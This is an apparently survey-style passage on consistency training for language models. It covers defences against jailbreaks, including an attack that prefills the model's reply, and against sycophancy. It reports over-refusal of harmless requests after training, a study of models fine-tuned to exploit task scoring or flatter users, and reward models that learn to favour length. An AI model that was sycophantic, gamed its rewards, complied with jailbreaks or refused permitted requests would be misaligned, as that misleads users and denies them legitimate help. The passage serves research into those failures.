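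Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the plain prompt's activations into the model while it processed the cued prompt. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at one layer gave only 65%. Training the same model with ACT gave 64%, so training achieved less than half of the gain from the first test.

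### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues paired harmful requests with misleadingly framed versions of the same requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the framed one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, BCT cut attack success on the ClearHarm test from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. The table averages ClearHarm results with those from a second set of attacks. It also averages results from two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

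| Model | Attack success, untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered, untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

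BCT was the better defence on all five models but also caused more over-refusal on each. The increase was 3 to 5 points on the Gemma models and 18 on Gemini. Part of that difference arises because Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate using a combined score for safety and helpfulness. Some milder settings of BCT on Gemini reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

The training data may also explain some of the over-refusal. Every framed prompt in the data contains a harmful request, and every saved reply is a refusal. A model could therefore achieve a low BCT loss by refusing anything with an elaborate framing, whatever the request. The standard remedy is to add harmless requests with their ordinary answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out so that they could compare the methods on their own.

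The over-refusal figures are imprecise. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, and the 95% interval for BCT's 75.5% on Gemini runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. Another copy of Gemini classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched the researchers' on 79% of a deliberately difficult sample. The prompts were chosen because they resemble harmful requests, so the figures don't measure how often the model would refuse typical users.

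Irpan and colleagues argue that the model's own fresh replies make better targets than replies from older models. The jailbreak results are mixed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on its predecessor's replies, 12.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 85.1% of harmless requests, arguably a better balance than BCT's. When Gemma 3 27B was trained on an older model's replies, 11.8% of attacks succeeded, but the model answered only 76.6% of harmless requests, well below the 91.2% it answered after BCT.

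### Sycophancy and accuracy

The sycophancy experiments used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The first three results columns show how often a model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and the last three show accuracy without suggestions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion, untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy, untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
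| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT both reduced sycophancy by 10 to 15 points, and accuracy mostly stayed level or rose slightly. Gemini was much less sycophantic before training. ACT raised its resistance to sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2.

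Irpan and colleagues found that the source of the training answers mattered a great deal. When they trained Gemini on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### What the losses change inside the model

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on cued and plain prompts moved further apart. When they trained it with ACT, the BCT loss hardly fell. A model can therefore learn to give matching answers to the two prompts even as its activations on them diverge. Training Gemini with both losses gave nearly the same jailbreak results as BCT alone, possibly because BCT's gradients were much larger than ACT's.

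*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) added two more places to compare the model's processing of the plain and cued prompts. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two prompts' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the cosine distance between activations in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

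Across five models, AttCT left about 2% of the original sycophancy effect on a held-out test and MLPCT left 19%, both better than BCT. AttCT also did best on jailbreaks, with ACT close behind, whereas Irpan and colleagues had found BCT clearly better than ACT. On Gemma 3 27B, ClearHarm attack success was 49% before BCT training on jailbreaks and 51% after, while in Irpan and colleagues' experiments BCT reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two groups used different training data and fine-tuning methods, so neither ranking seems safe to generalise.

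BCT was clearly better when the problem lay in the reply or the course of a conversation. In one attack, an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply to steer it towards compliance. BCT completely removed this attack's effect on the harmful prompts tested. The internal losses gave almost no training signal, because they compare positions in the prompt and the failure appears in the reply.

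Invariance to one kind of pressure sometimes carried over to another. BCT on jailbreaks cut the sycophancy effect to 42% of its original size. But using BCT to keep replies calm after repeated rejection by the user raised ClearHarm attack success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

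### Training on the model's current replies

BCT saves its replies before training starts, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write a reply $y$ to the cued prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, which has the plain prompt, then scores every token. The difference at token $t$ is

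$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

The sum of these differences, averaged over the model's own replies, is $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x))$, which reverses the order of the two distributions in BCT's loss. If the original model refuses a plain harmful request 99% of the time and the model in training refuses the framed version 60% of the time, BCT's divergence is 0.46 and the reversed one is 1.18. The reversed divergence is larger because it puts more weight on replies that the model in training gives often and the original almost never gives.

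On-policy training reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers across three models from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for a BCT-style baseline. The baseline also caused a 28-point drop on a mathematics test in one case, while on-policy training largely avoided such losses of general ability.

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. This is a more demanding test than a fixed list of attacks, much like the harder searches for harmful pixel changes that image researchers now use. With on-policy training, the defence held on about 99% of held-out requests. The size of its lead over the baseline is unclear. In the abstract, the baseline defence succeeded 87% of the time, but in the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests.

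Han and colleagues use the same loss for a task unrelated to style. They give the frozen copy a relevant safety fact and train the model to reply as if it had also been given the fact. The loss only makes two replies agree, so its effect depends on how the designer builds the pairs.

### When the clean answer is bad

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on plain prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests cases where it may not. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The table shows the change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

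| Induced behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading feature of reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 90% of runs. BCT's increase could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 35% of its runs.

Irpan and colleagues may not have seen this amplification because they started with models that usually answered plain prompts well and filtered out examples where the models didn't. If a model misbehaves on 60% of plain prompts and 40% of cued ones, training it to treat cued prompts like plain ones raises the second figure to 60%. Africa and Mani give this kind of explanation, saying that their models' replies to plain prompts were often already sycophantic.

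Their own example makes the explanation harder to accept. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, but the sample plain prompt is only a request for a greatest common divisor, with no answer for the model to confirm. The plain replies might still have contained the stock praise and validation that Africa and Mani found in sycophantic replies, and training could then have reinforced them.

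The effect also depended heavily on the starting model. Across methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had only been trained to predict text, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions trained to follow instructions. Most models that people use have been trained to follow instructions, so the result is mainly a warning about applying consistency training before that step.

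### Cues that carry information

The causal argument requires that style not affect the correct answer. A user's opinion meets this requirement, since suggesting B doesn't make B correct. But the opinion may still be evidence about the answer, just as a running sprinkler is evidence about the season without affecting it.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 40% and B, C and D 20% each. A user who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the wrong answers at random, suggests B. The probability of B should then rise to 64% and the probability of A fall to 18%. A model trained to ignore the suggestion still answers A. If the training procedure had picked B at random, ignoring the suggestion would have been correct.

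Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured this loss in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a reinforcement-learning method called rate matching, which rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. Then they took questions that the models got wrong unaided and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates sharply and by about the same amount.

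The tests by Chua and colleagues and by Irpan and colleagues use only wrong suggestions, so ignoring a suggestion always counts as an improvement. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT with targets that depended on whether the cue was right. The model then stayed more responsive to correct cues but resisted fewer wrong ones. They point to a reinforcement-learning method that may avoid the problem by rewarding correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong.

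The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. As with image alterations, the models became invariant mainly to the changes they had seen. All the training cues came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. Using cues at four positions in BCT training made it work at the end of the prompt too, although on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front.

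Gupta and colleagues tested whether training had removed the mechanism behind cue following. They replaced the activations of a small set of attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer with those from the uncued prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. All four methods therefore left the mechanism in use but reduced its effect. This differs from the earlier picture of BCT as a separate kind of solution, though the earlier measurements didn't examine these heads.

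These experiments used small models that answered without written reasoning, but BCT and rate matching were designed for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such models might use a correct hint differently.

### Reward models and the causal argument

The consistency-training papers adopt the invariance penalty without deriving it from a causal graph. Chua and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning should predict what it does on related prompts. Irpan and colleagues emphasise that developers don't have to keep rewriting target replies. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose consistency as a general training goal for language models and treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance. One of their proposed objectives adds the familiar $\lambda$-weighted penalty to the ordinary loss.

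Researchers make the causal argument explicitly for reward models. A reward model learns to score replies from people's choices between pairs of them, and developers use these scores to train a language model. If people tend to choose longer replies, the reward model may learn to favour length itself, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from counterfactual invariance, which means that the score should be the same if only the length had been different. Making matched pairs is hard because nobody can easily halve a reply's length and leave everything else unchanged. They therefore use a condition on the distribution of scores, as Veitch and colleagues did. They sort replies into bins by length and minimise

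$$-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}),$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected replies to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are.

The condition is necessary for invariance only if the causal graph is right, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues' own sycophancy experiment shows how it can go wrong. They added "Yes, you are right" to the chosen reply in 80% of pairs and to the rejected reply in the rest. An ideal reward model would give every chosen reply 1 and every rejected reply 0, regardless of the phrase. But its average score would be 0.8 for replies with the phrase and 0.2 for those without, so it would still incur a penalty. They also test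 a version that compares scores separately among chosen and rejected replies, and the ideal model's penalty under that version would be zero in this example.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's representation into causal and non-causal factors. On chosen replies to mathematics problems, the model's average score varied across length bins with a standard deviation of only 0.03. This figure means little without accuracy, because a model that gave every reply the same score would have a standard deviation of zero.

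Other causal work on reward models changes the training data. *RRM* (2024) uses a causal framework to separate signals that depend on the prompt from features that raise the score whatever the prompt, and derives a data augmentation method from it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write pairs of replies that differ mainly in one relevant quality. It also attaches pairs of replies to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. This trains a reward model that favours bullet points, for example, not to reward them when the reply is off topic.

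These tie labels act much like an invariance penalty. If a tie counts as half a preference in each direction, its loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the two scores are equal. A difference of 2 between the scores raises the loss to 1.127. The increase of 0.434 equals the KL divergence from an even split to the model's predicted preference.
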